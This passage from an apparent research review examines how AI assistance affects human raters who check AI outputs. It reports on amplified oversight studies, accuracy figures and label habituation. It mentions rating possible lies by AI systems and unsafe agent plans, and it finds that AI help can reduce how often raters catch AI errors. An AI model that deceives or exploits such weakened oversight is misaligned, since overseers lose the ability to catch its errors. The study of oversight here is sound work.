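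The case for human review of every item gets weaker as models improve. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web, and predicted the results from how people had responded in 2024. Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7%. Sol's true accuracy may be higher, because the researchers examined 20 of its apparent mistakes and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

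### People who rate AI outputs

AI companies pay people to rate their models' outputs and use the ratings to train the models and test their safety. As the outputs get longer and harder to judge, companies have a reason to give raters an AI assistant. Researchers call this amplified oversight when it is meant to help people supervise systems that may be more capable than they are. But the assistant may make the same mistakes as the model under review.

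Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested different ways of helping raters at Google DeepMind judge whether sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's judgment for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

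The researchers then varied how much of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences raters could see. Each of ten groups saw either nothing or some combination of its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together were right about 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on those it had got wrong, despite warnings in several places on the screen that the AI's information could mislead them.

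Showing raters quotations and search results without a verdict worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining a majority vote of these raters with the AI's confident verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Without a verdict to agree with, raters have to decide for themselves what the evidence proves.

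One of these figures may be wrong. If unassisted raters scored 71.3% and 61.5% on the two kinds of sentence, they should have averaged about 67%, but the paper reports 69.3%. That average would fit if they had scored about 66%, not 61.5%, on the sentences the AI got wrong, and then the evidence may have slightly lowered accuracy on those sentences. The finding that evidence helps without misleading anyone therefore needs another test.

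The benefit also faded. By a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that helps new recruits in testing could therefore hinder an organisation's experienced staff.

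Later studies tried other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks, with less success. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI had low confidence. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the AI's 37.7% by less than one question on a 122-question test. Raters improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points, a non-significant gain, where they were not. They therefore gained mostly by adopting good answers rather than by catching bad ones.

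Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that helping raters can reduce the number of AI errors they correct. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI systems and potentially unsafe plans for AI agents. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet. The researchers randomised the order and hid the AI's confidence to discourage raters from simply choosing its top answer.

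Sonnet working alone got 347 of every 1,000 items wrong. A vote of three unassisted raters got 127 of those right, while a vote of three raters who had seen the candidates got 71 right. Overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it) because the assisted raters did better on the items that Sonnet got right. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed the loss of nearly half the corrections. A second method, in which the AI split each task into parts and asked people about the uncertain ones, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but reduced corrections by almost as much.

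The type of mistake also matters for safety. Raters without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans, while raters with the two kinds of help recognised 81.2% and 84.9%. Accuracy on safe plans was higher with help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused these differences.

Their results also show limits to confidence-based sorting. A perfect rule for choosing between the human and AI answers would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The rules they tested did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better source. One reason is that the models' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini about 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Sorting worked in the two fact-checking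 studies, but an organisation can't assume it will work for detecting deception or unsafe plans.

### When almost everything carries a label

A label that appears on nearly every item carries little information. Suppose that 10% of AI-assisted items contain a serious error, compared with 5% of other items. If AI helped with a fifth of the items, the average error rate is 6%, so a labelled item's 10% risk is well above average. If AI helped with 95% of them, the average is 9.75%, and a labelled item is barely riskier than average. At that point, a missing label is more informative than a label, provided that people disclose honestly, and a reviewer can reasonably stop paying attention to the labels.

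Habituation is a different process, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it, even if it remains just as informative. One example is alert fatigue in hospitals, where clinicians see so many automatic warnings that they dismiss even important ones. People seem likely to habituate to AI labels too, since the labels look the same every time and usually require no action.

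Most of the experiments on labels lasted less than an hour, so they measured responses to a label that was still fairly new to people. The eye-tracking study of programmers found no sign that seeing earlier labels changed reading times, but each person saw labels in only two files. Vicente and Matute's results on how caution changes during a session are mixed. In their first experiment, unwarned people followed the AI's bad advice more as the session went on, while people told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time stayed cautious. In their third, people made more mistakes in the second half of the AI-assisted phase than in the first, and the general warning didn't clearly prevent this. Both experiments used a single message at the start, so any fading of caution could be due to forgetting or growing trust in the AI rather than habituation to a repeated label.

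A proper test would follow reviewers for weeks. Researchers could randomly assign some to see a label on every AI-assisted item and others to see none, then plant similar errors in the first and eighth weeks. If the label helped in the first week but not the eighth, its effect would have worn off. The test needs the unlabelled group because practice and fatigue also change how well people check, as the improvement among Jain's raters shows. A third group could see labels only on the items most likely to be wrong. Those labels should stay informative for longer, but reviewers might check the unlabelled items less. To detect that, researchers would need to plant enough errors in the unlabelled items.
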